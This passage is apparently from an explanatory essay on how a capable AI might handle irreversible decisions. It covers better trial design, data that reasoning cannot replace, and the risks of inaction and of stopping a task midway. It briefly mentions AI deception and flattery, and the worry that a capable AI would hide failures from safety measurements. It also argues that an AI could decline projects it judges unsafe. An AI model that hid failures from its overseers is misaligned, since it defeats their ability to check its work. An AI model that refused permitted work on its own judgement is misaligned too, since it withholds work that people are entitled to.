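A more capable AI could improve on human practice most clearly by designing better trials. Researchers might have foreseen some of the worst surprises in earlier cases with one more test, such as exposing human cells to TGN1412 fixed to a surface, or treating woodchucks with fialuridine for more than 12 weeks. An AI that had read everything known about these drugs might have proposed those tests. It could also build more accurate models, look for several independent arguments that an action is safe, and follow up weak signals that busy people ignore.

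A cautious AI might also speed up learning about AI. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of AI agents that worked as researchers, training models to reduce common alignment failures such as deception and flattery. Across ten kinds of failure, the agents' approach outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. This supports the hope of learning much more before a critical try. But the failures were chosen partly because researchers can measure success at reducing them, at least by proxies. Yudkowsky worries most about failures that a capable AI would hide from such measurements.

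A cautious AI might help most by advising people not to act. Yudkowsky argues that good engineers in unforgiving fields succeed mainly because they know which projects are beyond them. A space engineer asked to design a contagious virus that would stop people ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. An AI with similar judgement could turn down a project that even careful staging would not make safe.

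Such judgement may not come with ability. Liu and colleagues found that an agent's skill at knowing when to hold back was largely independent of how well it completed tasks. They conclude that making agents better at tasks will not close the gap by itself, so developers would have to train judgement about when to hold back directly.

Intelligence also cannot replace facts that nobody has collected. In 1942, no amount of reasoning could have replaced measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. An AI that suspected diethylstilbestrol was harmful could have recommended long animal studies, but it would still have had to wait for exposed daughters to grow up to see the effects on them. When the only informative test is the action itself, a more capable AI can describe the uncertainty better and may be able to narrow it, but it still has to decide without knowing the outcome. For the largest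 decisions, it also has to persuade people who may not want to wait.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

An uncertain AI might refuse to act. Refusing is sensible when all the danger comes from the action and people lose little by going without it. In the wilderness example, the government could still build later.

Refusing to act is unsafe when the danger is already on its way. One commenter on *Irretrievability* gives the example of a giant asteroid heading for the Earth. Trying to deflect it might fail, but if no one tries, everyone dies. In an epidemic, people fall ill while officials wait for a trial to finish. An AI that considers only the risks of acting will make the wrong choice in such cases, so it has to estimate the results of doing nothing as carefully as the results of acting.

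Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous. Once the agent has cancelled the traveller's flight, stopping leaves the traveller stranded. A cautious AI therefore has to plan safe stopping points before it begins, because the last safe moment to stop may come before it notices anything wrong.

Finally, one AI's refusal does not stop others from acting. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and a well-intentioned AI might agree and decline to help. Christiano, who shares many of his worries, considers "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy because it would require countries to cooperate in ways they have often failed to. If a less careful developer went ahead anyway, the refusal would have delayed the superintelligence but left the decision to build it with that developer.
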